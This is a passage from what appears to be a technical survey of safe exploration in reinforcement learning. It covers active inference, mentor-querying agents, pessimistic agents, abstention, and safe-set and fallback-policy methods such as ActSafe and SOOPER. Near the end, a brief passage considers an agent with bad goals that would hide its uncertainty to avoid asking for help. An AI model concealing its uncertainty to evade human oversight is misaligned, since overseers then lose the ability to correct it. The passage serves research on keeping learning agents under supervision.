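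Information gain differs from the value of information because an observation can be informative without changing what the agent should do. Suppose the bridge is sound with probability only 0.2. Even a good report would raise this only to 0.69, below the 5/6 needed to cross, so the car should turn back without inspecting. But the inspection would yield 0.36 bits of information, the same as when the probability is 0.8. An agent that values each bit at more than 2.8 points would therefore inspect, even though the result couldn't change its decision. Wei makes the general point that gathering information can distract an agent from its task unless its preferences are strong enough.

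The best argument for the information term, also from Wei, is that it partly corrects an open-loop planner's failure to account for what it will learn. Adding the term lowers an upper bound on how far the planner falls short of the Bayes-optimal policy. However, the proof assumes that every action yields at least 2.9 bits of information, and a report with two possible results yields at most 1 bit. Showing that the planner actually does better would also require a lower bound on the possible loss.

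Friston, Da Costa and colleagues tested the idea in *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), using a puzzle with three coloured balls. The agent can look at one ball at a time and must choose a colour. The colour of the middle ball determines which ball gives the right answer. The agent knows how the puzzle works except for this rule. It has 81 candidate rules and looks for observations that distinguish between them.

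When the agent's objective included information gain about hidden states, parameters and candidate rules, it found the rule after 19.4 trials on average. With only information gain about hidden states, it needed 28.5. With no information gain, about half the runs failed to find the rule in 64 trials. In one of the 64 runs with the full objective, the agent settled on a wrong rule after six trials.

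These results show that choosing informative observations speeds up learning, but not that it is safe. Until the agent settled on a rule, it did not prefer right answers to wrong ones, so it made mistakes freely to learn from them. The experiment also compared the agent only with weaker versions of itself, not with a Bayes-adaptive planner or a meta-trained policy. Friston and colleagues argue that an agent "cannot learn to be curious" because the value of an observation depends on beliefs that keep changing. This objection is fair for a policy that uses only the current observation, but a recurrent policy can also respond to its history.

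*AXIOM* (2025) applied active inference to simple video games. Its agent learned to play ten games within 10,000 steps each and outperformed popular deep reinforcement learning methods given the same amount of experience. Some of this advantage may come from its built-in assumptions about objects, which suit games with a few coloured shapes moving along smooth paths.

Designers also have to write the preferences by hand. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) compared four ways to do this in a 3×3 grid, where agents had to reach the opposite corner. With a firm goal for each step, all ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards, but they learned less about the rest of the grid. Agents with only a final goal failed more often but discovered all six shortest paths, which might help if one became blocked.

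Critics have questioned the theory's foundations. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) argues that the information term comes only from a non-standard definition, not from extending ordinary free energy into the future. According to *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019), the objective matches the standard Bayesian measure of information gain only if the agent's inference is exact and the outcomes are deterministic. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) shows that the standard scheme maximises reward only one step ahead, even with exact inference and all the weight on reward. A recursive version maximises it over longer periods.

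In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) point out that planning by ordinary inference can produce plans that rely on good luck, because it treats the desired outcome as something to explain. They add one correction that stops this and others that account for information. In three grid worlds, the full method did better than versions without either part. In some of these worlds, a sensing action's only benefit was to teach the agent about the environment's unknown parameters. The full method found such actions, which an earlier method had missed.

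*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), which supports active inference, acknowledges that Bayesian reinforcement learning and POMDP planning also represent uncertainty and explore. It claims only that active inference does so in a more unified way. An agent that can plan properly over its beliefs gains nothing from a separate information term in its objective and may choose worse actions because of it. For an agent that can't, the term is a useful approximation, but someone has to choose its weight.

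### Foraging among predators

*Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* (Szczecina, 2026) compares acting, abstaining and inspecting in a simulation. Each run has 50 agents, 150 pieces of food and 20 stationary predators, and lasts up to 750 steps. Agents die if they touch a predator or run out of energy. They see a label, "food" or "predator", that is wrong with probability $\epsilon$. They combine this label with a second noisy signal to get a probability.

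The *blind* agents approach whatever is more likely to be food. The *sceptical* agents approach or avoid something only if they are at least 65% sure what it is, and otherwise abstain. The *verifying* agents use the same threshold, but when unsure they stop and spend energy on a more accurate look.

All three kinds of agent survived for about 700 steps when $\epsilon$ was 0.1 or less. As the noise increased, the blind agents' survival fell from about 650 steps at $\epsilon = 0.2$ to 200 at $\epsilon = 0.5$. The other two declined more gradually, and the verifying agents survived longest. In a harsher version, predators were 1.5 times as likely to look like food as food was to look like a predator. At the highest noise level in this version, the sceptical agents did about as badly as the blind ones, while the verifying agents still did well.

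Verifying took time and energy, and as the noise increased, starvation caused a larger share of the verifying agents' deaths. That share overstates the harm of verifying, because it also rises when predators kill fewer agents. At high noise levels, the verifying agents ate more on average than the others because they lived longer.

All three policies were fixed, so no agent learned when a closer look was worth the energy. Szczecina set the 65% threshold by hand and used it for both food and predators, although mistaking a predator for food is fatal and the reverse only means missing a meal. At a bridge that is sound with probability 0.8, a verifying agent with this threshold would cross without inspecting and lose 2 on average. It should skip the inspection there only if it is at least about 96% sure the bridge is sound.

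## Can an agent that asks for help learn without making fatal mistakes?

The car at the bridge knew the probabilities and could inspect before crossing. An agent without these advantages may face the *Heaven or Hell problem*. It starts with two actions. One leads permanently to a state that gives a reward of 1 on every later step, and the other leads permanently to a state that gives 0. The agent has no information about which action is which.

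Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use this problem to show why an agent that learns only by trial can't be guaranteed to do well. Over $T$ steps, the wrong choice loses $T-1$. Choosing by coin flip loses half of that on average, and no other rule can guarantee a smaller average loss, because the agent can't try an option without committing to it permanently.

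Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming that errors are recoverable. Many proofs assume that the agent returns to the start after each episode, or that it can get from any state to any other. Others compare the agent only with the best policy from its current state. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, since every action there earns 0. In a smaller body of work, the agent is told in advance which actions are unsafe, as in many constrained problems. Plaut and colleagues instead let the agent ask for help.

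### Why trying everything ends badly

An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if its expected return approaches the best return still available to it, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This standard is lenient because past mistakes don't count against the agent. Yet Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent that meets it will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or permanently lose the ability to cause its own destruction. They call the second outcome incapacitation because an autopilot that cannot crash its plane, for example, has lost most of its control over the plane.

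The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. Suppose the agent tries some behaviour only a limited number of times. Then there is another environment that looks identical so far, but where one more try would bring maximal reward forever. An agent with a guarantee for every environment can't ignore that possibility, so it must keep trying every behaviour in every situation that keeps recurring. If one of those behaviours has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving 500 tries is about 0.7%, and it goes to zero as the tries continue.

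One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He never tested it, accepting that he might be missing something wonderful. A Bayes-optimal agent can make the same choice. In one of their examples, the agent should try an unproven action early on. After a failed try at step 100, however, the probability that the action will ever yield reward is below 1%, so another try isn't worth the reward the agent would give up.

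The theorem concerns unlimited time and a guarantee that covers every computable environment, so it doesn't predict that a particular robot will destroy itself within a year. It does show that eventual optimality in every environment is the wrong goal where some mistakes can't be undone. Cohen and colleagues propose the more modest goal of doing at least as well as a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, leaves all exploration to the mentor, handing over control with a probability that rises with the information it expects to gain. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of handing over control goes to zero.

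### A mentor and a measure of similarity

Mentee's guarantee puts no bound on how long any of this takes. Plaut and colleagues wanted a bound for a limited number of steps. In their model, the agent starts with no knowledge of the environment, never sees a reward and never gets a reset. On each step it may ask the mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state. *Regret* here is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state and act separately. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent reaches Hell, the agent's regret is $T-1$.

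Regret should grow more slowly than $T$, so that the agent's average shortfall per step goes to zero. The number of questions it asks should also grow more slowly than $T$, so that the agent gradually becomes self-sufficient.

A real agent almost never sees exactly the same state twice, so the mentor's answers are useless unless they carry over to similar states. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume *local generalisation*. Let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action in state $s$, and let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in that state. For some constant $L$ and every pair of states $s$ and $s'$,

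$$\bigl|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\bigr| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

The left side compares two actions taken in the current state $s$, the one the mentor would choose there and the one the mentor chose in $s'$. If $L = 0.5$ and the mentor braked in a state at a distance of 0.02 from the current one, then braking now is at most 1 percentage point more likely to end in catastrophe than the action the mentor would choose now. The final theorem makes the same assumption about the probabilities of reaching each next state.

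The algorithm combines an ordinary learner, which predicts the mentor's actions, with a test of familiarity. On each step:

1. The learner proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through the states in which it asked for help because they were unfamiliar, keeps those where the mentor chose the proposed action, and finds the nearest.
3. If the nearest is further away than a threshold $\varepsilon$, or there is none, the agent asks, does what the mentor shows and stores the new state with that action.
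4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

On randomly chosen steps, the agent also trains the learner on the mentor's answer, asking for one if it hasn't already. In one version, the learner keeps a weight for each of many candidate policies. Whenever a candidate disagrees with the mentor's answer, its weight falls by a factor of about 2.7 relative to those that agree.

Step 2 ignores states where the mentor took a different action from the one the learner proposes. If the learner proposes accelerating, a nearby state in which the mentor braked is no evidence that accelerating is safe. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent has no stored states at the start, so it asks the mentor for help before its first move.

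### From few mistakes to high reward

The proof consists of three *reductions*, each of which turns an algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for a harder one.

If a learner sees the mentor's action after every prediction and the mentor's policy is among the candidates, standard results limit the learner's mistakes over $T$ steps to roughly $d \log T$, where $d$ measures how varied the candidates are. A learner that sees the mentor's action at only $k$ randomly chosen steps makes about $T/k$ times as many mistakes. For example, it makes about 10 times as many if it sees 100,000 actions in a million steps.

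The next reduction adds the familiarity test. The agent acts alone only when the mentor has chosen the same action in a situation within distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one, so a wrong action adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the chance of catastrophe. If the learner makes $R$ mistakes, the total is at most $L\varepsilon R$. This total has to go to zero because small risks accumulate. An agent with a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell had proved a similar result for a specific algorithm, with safety as the only goal, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024).

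The total goes to zero as the planned number of steps grows, because the designer chooses a smaller $\varepsilon$ for a longer deployment. An agent that will run longer is therefore more careful from its first step.

The last reduction shows that an algorithm with this safety guarantee also earns a high reward. Plaut and colleagues divide the regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor and the loss from taking worse actions in the states the agent reaches. The safety guarantee holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation, so they can choose definitions that capture how the agent departs from the states the mentor would reach. One such departure can reduce the reward at every later step, so the regret can be up to $T+1$ times the bound on catastrophe.

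Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first guarantee of its kind for infinitely many states without resets. Earlier proofs by Kosoy and by Maillard and colleagues, both from 2019, cover only finitely many states, and their regret bounds grow in proportion to that number. Kosoy's result is stronger in that his agent can approach optimal reward with a mediocre mentor, as long as the mentor acts only safely and has some chance of choosing the best action. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent nearly matches its mentor.

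### How many questions is that?

If a state consists of $n$ numbers, the bounds on regret and on questions both grow as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The table shows what this means for the questions.

| Dimensions $n$ | Questions in a million steps | Share of steps | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | $10^{12}$ |
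| 5 | 320,000 | 32% | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 530,000 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

A car that makes ten decisions a second takes a million steps in 28 hours. With two-dimensional states, it would need more than 3,000 years to reduce its questions to one per hundred steps. States based on camera images would have thousands of dimensions, unless a designer found a much shorter description that still contained everything relevant to safety.

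Much of this bound comes from the algorithm's design, though bounds like this are often pessimistic. The share in the table counts only the random questions that train the learner. With ten dimensions and a million steps, the agent would ask on at least 53% of steps even if it never met anything unfamiliar. The threshold $\varepsilon$ would also be loose, at about 0.28, compared with 0.01 in two dimensions.

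The agent asks so many questions because it has to cover the whole space of states with examples. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a dataset collected before deployment would remove much of that need. They accept that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Plaut describes such theorems as "conceptual signposts" for people who design real systems. That is fair for the general design, in which an ordinary learner acts in familiar states and asks in unfamiliar ones, but a hospital couldn't use the theorem to work out how many surgeons it needs to supervise its robots.

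### A pessimist that respects precedent

The familiarity test needs a distance between states. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) avoids this requirement by giving the agent a belief over a very large set of possible worlds. On each step, the agent selects world-models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$. It then finds the policy with the best worst-case return across those models.

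Suppose four models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. On a scale from 0 to 1, a shortcut is worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0 in these models, respectively, and the usual route is worth 0.5 in all four. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent considers only the first three models and takes the shortcut, which is worth at least 0.7 in each. With $\beta = 0.99$, it also considers the fourth and stays on the usual route.

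Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also learns from a mentor. It samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor's behaviour from its beliefs, then estimates what the mentor would earn in that world. If this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. For example, if the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5 and the mentor's estimated value is 0.9, the agent would defer to the mentor 20% of the time. It also defers whenever all its options have a worst-case value of zero.

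Over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position, and the probability of asking for help goes to zero. The safety result concerns *unprecedented* events. For any event that a program could recognise within set limits on time and memory, if $\beta$ is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent never causes the event unless the mentor has already caused it.

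To prove this, Cohen and Hutter pair the true world with a twin that is identical until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until the event happens, the agent cannot tell the two worlds apart by observation, so the twin never loses probability relative to the true world. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore always includes the twin among the models it considers. In the twin, causing the event is worth nothing, so the agent does something else or asks for help.

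The designers never have to describe the event, or even think of it. A coffee robot of this kind would not be the first to break a vase, even if nobody had told it about vases. This is the most direct way in the literature to avoid hazards that nobody listed. The same reasoning applies to harmless events that have never happened before, so a sufficiently pessimistic robot would leave the first use of a new mug to its mentor.

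The required pessimism can be extreme. The probability that the agent breaks the precedent is at most $1-\beta$ divided by the twin's initial probability. If the twin starts at one in a million, keeping this bound to 1% requires a $\beta$ of at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter reply that a long period of mentor-led experience beforehand would raise the true world's probability, and the twin's along with it.

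The agent can do better than its mentor instead of just copying it. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which pays 1, and tails, which pays 0.5. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

### Learning when nobody answers

Liaw and Plaut remove the mentor and let the agent *abstain* instead. On each step, the agent sees a situation and either follows a policy it learned earlier or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0 and reveals nothing about what acting would have earned. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent knows how far each situation is from the centre of its training data, where acting earns a positive reward. It also knows that the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

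They prove that some caution is necessary. If very distant situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite, an agent that always acts on its first step can have infinite expected regret. Caution can also leave the agent unable to learn. Suppose the agent will face 1,000 situations, each at a distance of 1,000, and $L = 1$. A single attempt can lose 999 if the policy generalises badly, but abstaining throughout gives up 1,000 if it generalises well. The agent has no closer situations to practise on, so no algorithm does well in both cases.

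Their algorithm draws a safe-to-explore region with a radius of $\ln T$ around the centre and divides it into small boxes. Outside the region, the agent always abstains. Inside, it acts in each box until the evidence shows that acting there is harmful, which means that

$$\hat\mu_B + \gamma(k_B) + L\sqrt{n}\,w < 0$$

Here $\hat\mu_B$ is the average reward so far in box $B$, $\gamma(k_B)$ is a margin for noise that shrinks as the number of attempts $k_B$ grows, and the last term allows for differences within a box of width $w$. The agent is thus optimistic about the uncertain reward in every nearby box, but not in distant ones.

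The region's radius stays fixed during a run but increases with the planned number of steps, from 6.9 for a thousand steps to 13.8 for a million. With $L = 1$, a mistake at the edge of the larger region causes a loss of about 14, which an agent can make up over a million steps. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that an agent can make up any loss if it runs for long enough, so whether a loss is "irreparable" depends on the length of the run.

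Regret grows as $T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}$, again without constants and logarithms, plus the expected number of situations outside the region. For a million steps, the first term is about 32,000 in two dimensions and 320,000 in ten. In two dimensions, the omitted logarithms multiply this term by about 2,600, so the bound is not useful at a million steps. The region would then contain about 600,000 boxes, so an agent whose experience was spread evenly would visit each only once or twice.

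### Do the assumptions hold?

All the results that use distances need a measure of similarity that captures every danger. A stricter threshold can correct a measure that is out of scale, but not one that leaves out a relevant feature. For example, a robot that describes a surface only by the positions of the mugs on it would measure a distance of zero between a surface with a vase and the same surface without one. The detectors tested on CoinRun mostly missed the moved coin, which suggests that this failure is realistic.

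Plaut and colleagues defend the assumption of local generalisation with the example of a spot on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk did jump at 3 mm, a good description of the state would place the two cases far apart. The agent doesn't need to know that description, only how far the present state is from its nearest relevant precedent. This makes the assumption easier to accept but harder to check, because one can always imagine a suitable description after the fact. Plaut and colleagues concede that their algorithm needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar states, which nobody has. They also point out that without local generalisation, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even with a mentor whose policy would otherwise be easy to learn.

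Plaut would like agents to learn from near misses, but says such events are hard to represent under assumptions of smooth change. A car that passes within inches of another is in almost the same state as one that crashes, but only the crash is irreparable.

The mentor has to be safe as well as available. An agent that follows its mentor into Hell has no regret by the definition above. Cohen and Hutter add that people may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions without being able to recognise it when someone else proposes it. This is a reason to ask a mentor to act rather than to approve the agent's plan. An agent can also learn to correct an imperfect mentor's answers. The learner in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) incurs a penalty for each expert answer it requests and learns how to adjust the answers, with regret that grows roughly as the square root of $T$. But its losses are bounded,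 so it can tolerate the mistakes it learns from.

If an agent asks for help on 10% of steps and each answer takes as long as a step, one person can serve at most ten agents. If it asks on 53% of steps, each agent needs more than half of someone's time. Plaut replies that nobody should deploy an agent in a high-stakes setting without at least partial supervision, but expects commercial pressure to lead to such deployments anyway, which is one reason for studying abstention.

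Another objection is that an agent with bad goals would hide its uncertainty and avoid asking. Plaut agrees that it probably would. The proposal is a training method that gives an agent a reason to ask when it is unsure of its true objective. It isn't meant to catch an agent that already has bad goals. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because its agent asks whenever the algorithm requires it.

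Computation is the main obstacle for the pessimistic agent. Updating a belief over every world that a program could simulate is impossible in practice, and Cohen and Hutter say that their agent is tractable only with very simple sets of models. They hope that approximations will preserve its behaviour, but one that drops improbable models could easily drop the twins on which the safety proof depends. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues needs less computation, but still a lot, because it has to build a large collection of candidate policies to represent all possible ones.

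Liaw and Plaut also assume that each situation is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, so the agent's actions can't affect the situations it faces later. This excludes the traps that make the Heaven or Hell problem hard, and it doesn't hold for a car, whose situation depends on what it did a moment ago. The mentor results, by contrast, allow actions to have lasting consequences. The abstaining agent also needs an option that is safe in every situation, and stopping often doesn't qualify.

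## How can an agent explore while staying safe?

An agent that can't safely stop may still have a slow, dependable way to finish its task. A car, for example, could fall back on a careful driving style that its designers have tested, and try something new only when it can still safely return to that style. Methods for *safe exploration* use such prior knowledge to keep an agent safe while it learns.

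They hold the agent to a stricter standard than most constrained methods do. If $\pi_n$ is the policy in episode $n$, $f$ is the true environment and $d$ is the cost limit, then

$$J_c(\pi_n, f) \le d \quad \text{for every episode } n$$

The car whose multiplier took eight rounds to rise far enough would fail this test, even though it later settled at the limit. The agent needs some prior knowledge because it has to choose its first policy before it has collected any data.

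### How safe sets grow

One family of methods starts with a *safe set*, a small collection of options that the designer knows to be safe, and enlarges it step by step. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, does this for a handful of settings, such as those of a drone's controller. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, describe how it works. A Gaussian process predicts the performance $\mu(x)$ of each setting $x$ with a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. Together they give a pessimistic bound $\ell(x) = \mu(x) - \beta\sigma(x)$ and an optimistic bound $u(x) = \mu(x) + \beta\sigma(x)$. A new setting $x'$ joins the safe set if some setting $x$ already in it satisfies

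$$\ell(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge h$$

where $h$ is the lowest acceptable performance and $L$ is the most that performance can change per unit of $x$.

Suppose $h = 0$, $L = 4$ and the pessimistic bound at $x = 1$ is 2. Performance can't fall by more than 2 within a distance of 0.5, so every setting from 0.5 to 1.5 is safe. If a test flight at 1.5 raises the pessimistic bound there to 1, the safe set extends to 1.75.

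SafeOpt chooses its next test from two groups of safe settings. *Expanders* are settings where a good result would enlarge the safe set, and *maximisers* are settings that could still be the best. The algorithm tests the setting in either group whose bounds are furthest apart. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), which applied a modified version to drones, notes that the most uncertain settings usually lie on the boundary of the safe set. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) proves that this rule must enlarge the safe set within a limited number of tests unless no further growth is possible.

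A search that looks only for high performance can miss the best setting. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains that such a search expands the safe set only while the best setting might lie near its boundary. If the search finds a good setting in the middle, it stays there, even if a better one lies just outside the set. Testing only at the boundary is also inefficient, because the algorithm runs many tests there before it looks inside.

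A robot might step safely off a ledge and then be unable to climb back, so *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) requires the agent to be able to reach each new state safely and return from it. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends this to environments with random outcomes. Its method keeps a pessimistic and an optimistic version of the safe set, and both include only states from which the agent can return.

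### Shields and recovery policies

Methods that track a safe set explicitly work for a few settings or a small grid, but not for a neural network with thousands of parameters. A *shield*, or safety filter, is easier to scale. It checks each action before the agent takes it and replaces any that might be unsafe. When a safety critic predicts danger, a *recovery policy* takes control for longer than a shield does and steers the agent away.

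Designers can add a shield to almost any learning algorithm. However, *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) points out that a shield can make exploration arbitrarily poor. For example, a car whose shield blocks every unfamiliar turning never collects the data to learn which of them are safe.

### ActSafe

ActSafe explores deliberately. It learns a model of the environment and keeps a set $\mathcal{F}_n$ of all the models that still fit the data. In its first phase it ignores the task's reward and solves

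$$\max_{\pi}\,\max_{f \in \mathcal{F}_n} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\Bigl[\sum_t \lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\Bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{f' \in \mathcal{F}_n} J_c(\pi, f') \le d$$

where $\sigma_n$ is the model's epistemic uncertainty. Among the policies that stay within the limit under the worst plausible model, the agent picks the one that could lead it through the most uncertain situations. With a limit of 8, a policy with expected costs of 5, 6 and 7 under three plausible models qualifies, while one with costs of 2, 3 and 9 does not. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent switches to maximising reward under the same constraint.

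As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within the limit and the final policy is close to the best one the agent can reach by safe expansion. The guarantee requires smooth dynamics, a calibrated model and a few policies that are safe from the start. The number of episodes needed grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64.

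On two simulated balancing tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, ActSafe never broke the safety constraints during ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with the average model and an exploration method with no safety mechanism both broke them, though both ended with a higher reward than ActSafe. On robot navigation from camera images, ActSafe broke the safety limit much less than earlier methods. It also found goals that a purely reward-seeking agent missed when rewards were rare. But in the image tasks the agents first collected 200,000 steps of data without any safety requirement, so these results don't show that an agent can stay safe when it starts without data.

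### SOOPER and its switching rule

During ActSafe's first phase, the agent may perform its task arbitrarily badly. SOOPER (Wendl et al., 2026) learns the task while exploring. It also replaces the search for a worst-case model with a simpler calculation.

SOOPER starts with a *prior policy* $\hat\pi$, which is safe but earns less reward than the agent could. Designers can train this policy in a simulator or on recorded data, pessimistically enough that it stays within the limit even though the real environment differs. The agent also learns a *world model*, an ensemble of networks that predict the next state. The disagreement among their predictions gives the uncertainty $\sigma_n$.

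Before each action, the agent estimates how much cost it would incur by taking that action and then following the prior policy:

$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\bigl(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda_c \lVert\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\rVert\bigr)\Bigr]$$

This is MOPO's penalty with the opposite sign, because it raises a cost instead of lowering a reward. If the weight $\lambda_c$ is large enough and the model is calibrated, the estimate is at least as high as the true expected cost.

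Let $C_t$ be the discounted cost so far in the episode, and $a_t$ the action that the exploration policy $\pi_n$ proposes. The agent follows

$$\begin{cases} \pi_n & \text{if } C_t + \gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t) < d \\ \hat\pi & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has incurred a cost of 6. If the pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost, discounted to the start of the episode, is 3, the total is 9 and the agent keeps exploring. If the estimate is 5, the total is 11 and the prior policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

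Handing over to the prior policy at that point is safe because the agent ran the same check one step earlier, covering the previous action and everything the prior policy would do after it, and the total was below 10. The agent can therefore visit places that the prior policy would avoid without showing that its exploration policy is safe as a whole, as long as it can still fall back on the prior policy.

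The estimate of 5 might consist of an expected cost of 2 and a penalty of 3 for uncertainty. If later episodes provide data about similar situations, the penalty might fall to 1 and the estimate to 3. The agent can then continue past the point where it used to hand over. This has the same effect as enlarging a safe set, but the agent doesn't have to keep a list of safe policies.

### Why simulated episodes end early

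The agent trains its exploration policy inside the world model, where it can try dangerous behaviour without harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the switching rule would switch control to the prior policy. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of the prior policy's return from that point.

Suppose a shortcut earns 3 before the rule hands over control, and the prior policy would then earn another 4. A longer route earns 9 and never triggers the rule. If simulated episodes continued past the handover, the shortcut might appear worth 12, so the agent would choose it and earn only 7 in reality. Ending simulated episodes at the handover makes the shortcut worth 7 in simulation too, so the agent learns to take the longer route.

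Wendl and colleagues tested a version of the algorithm without early endings on the cart-pole and race car tasks, and its costs stayed high. With early endings, the algorithm's costs fell and it used the prior policy less and less often. Early endings also remove the cost limit from the simulated problem, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it.

To this the agent adds an *intrinsic reward*, a bonus for visiting situations where the model is uncertain. It maximises

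$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t\bigl(\tilde r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda_r\lVert\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\rVert\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $\tilde r$ is the task reward, including the final reward when an episode ends early. The bonus sends the agent to places where it can improve its model, then fades as the model gets better. On the cart-pole task, an intermediate weight worked best. With a small bonus the agent explored too little to expand what it could safely do, and with a large one it gave up too much reward.

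### What the theorems guarantee

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The proof relies on three main assumptions:

- The dynamics are regular. The next state is a smooth function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise, and the designer knows bounds on how complex that function is and how quickly the dynamics, rewards and costs can change.
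- The uncertainty is calibrated. In every episode, the true dynamics lie within a known multiple of $\sigma_n$ from the model's prediction, for all states and actions.
- The prior policy is safe. It meets the limit in every environment that the agent considers possible at the start.

A second theorem bounds the regret over $N$ episodes, measured against the best safe policy. Leaving out logarithms, it grows no faster than

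$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the most that the data could reduce the model's uncertainty. If $\Gamma$ were constant, the average loss per episode would fall by a factor of 10 for every hundredfold increase in episodes. But $\Gamma$ grows with the amount of data. The average loss is sure to vanish only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$, which is true for very smooth dynamics but not for all.

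The regret theorem also assumes that the prior policy's expected future cost is no higher than the best policy's in any state. If this assumption fails, the agent may never reach the best policy. It converges instead to the best policy it can safely try with the prior policy as a fallback.

The bound is little help in estimating how long learning takes. The proof relies on random variation in the prior policy's actions to provide information about the actions the best policy would choose. With two controls that each range from −1 to 1, and a standard deviation of 0.1 in the prior policy's actions, this step alone contributes a factor of $e^{400}$ to the bound. The experiments are therefore the only useful evidence about learning speed.

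### Simulated robots and a real car

In the main test, Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies in simulators with the wrong physics, then let the agents keep learning under the correct physics. The five tasks were robot navigation, a race car, a cart-pole, a walking humanoid and a two-legged walker. They compared SOOPER with three methods that started from the same prior policies. One of these, SAILR, also uses a backup policy. The other two, CRPO and a primal-dual method, solve constrained problems without guaranteeing safety during training.

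SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks. On each one, it also matched or exceeded the reward of every other method that stayed within the limit. In a cart-pole task with camera images, it was the only method that met the constraint throughout.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that made 60 control decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Hitting a tyre incurred a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy at that moment, so a policy could hit tyres and still count as safe if the collisions were rare or gentle enough. Starting from a prior policy trained in simulation, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward and kept the average cost within the limit over five repetitions. It also improved safely from a prior policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving.

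A good prior policy also speeds up learning. In one navigation task, the researchers halved the goal's radius, which made it harder to find. Agents that learned their exploration policy from scratch failed within 200 episodes. An agent that started from the prior policy but used a simple braking rule as its fallback stayed safe, though it learned more slowly than SOOPER.

### Exploration as a requirement

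In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers argue that penalties like SOOPER's can be too conservative and that the exploration bonus is hard to tune. Their alternative, SBSRL, draws several possible models and requires the policy to meet a slightly tightened cost limit in each.

SBSRL requires each policy to pass through at least a set amount of uncertainty per episode, rather than using an exploration bonus. If the policy with the highest reward already meets this requirement, the agent follows it. When no safe policy can meet it, there is little left to learn, and exploration ends.

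The safety proof requires at least one sampled model to be close to the truth. In a problem with four state variables and moderate values for the other quantities in the bound (a complexity bound of 2 and a small-ball exponent of 1), ensuring this with 95% confidence takes about 490,000 models. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice. On the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, SBSRL stayed safe and came close to the best possible reward, while a version that applied the limit only to the average model exceeded it on both tasks. In three repetitions on a real race car, SBSRL also improved on its starting policy without exceeding the limit.

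### Optimism and pessimism together

UBP2 used its uncertainty signal as a bonus during training and as a penalty afterwards. SOOPER can use a bonus and a penalty at the same time because it applies them to different quantities.

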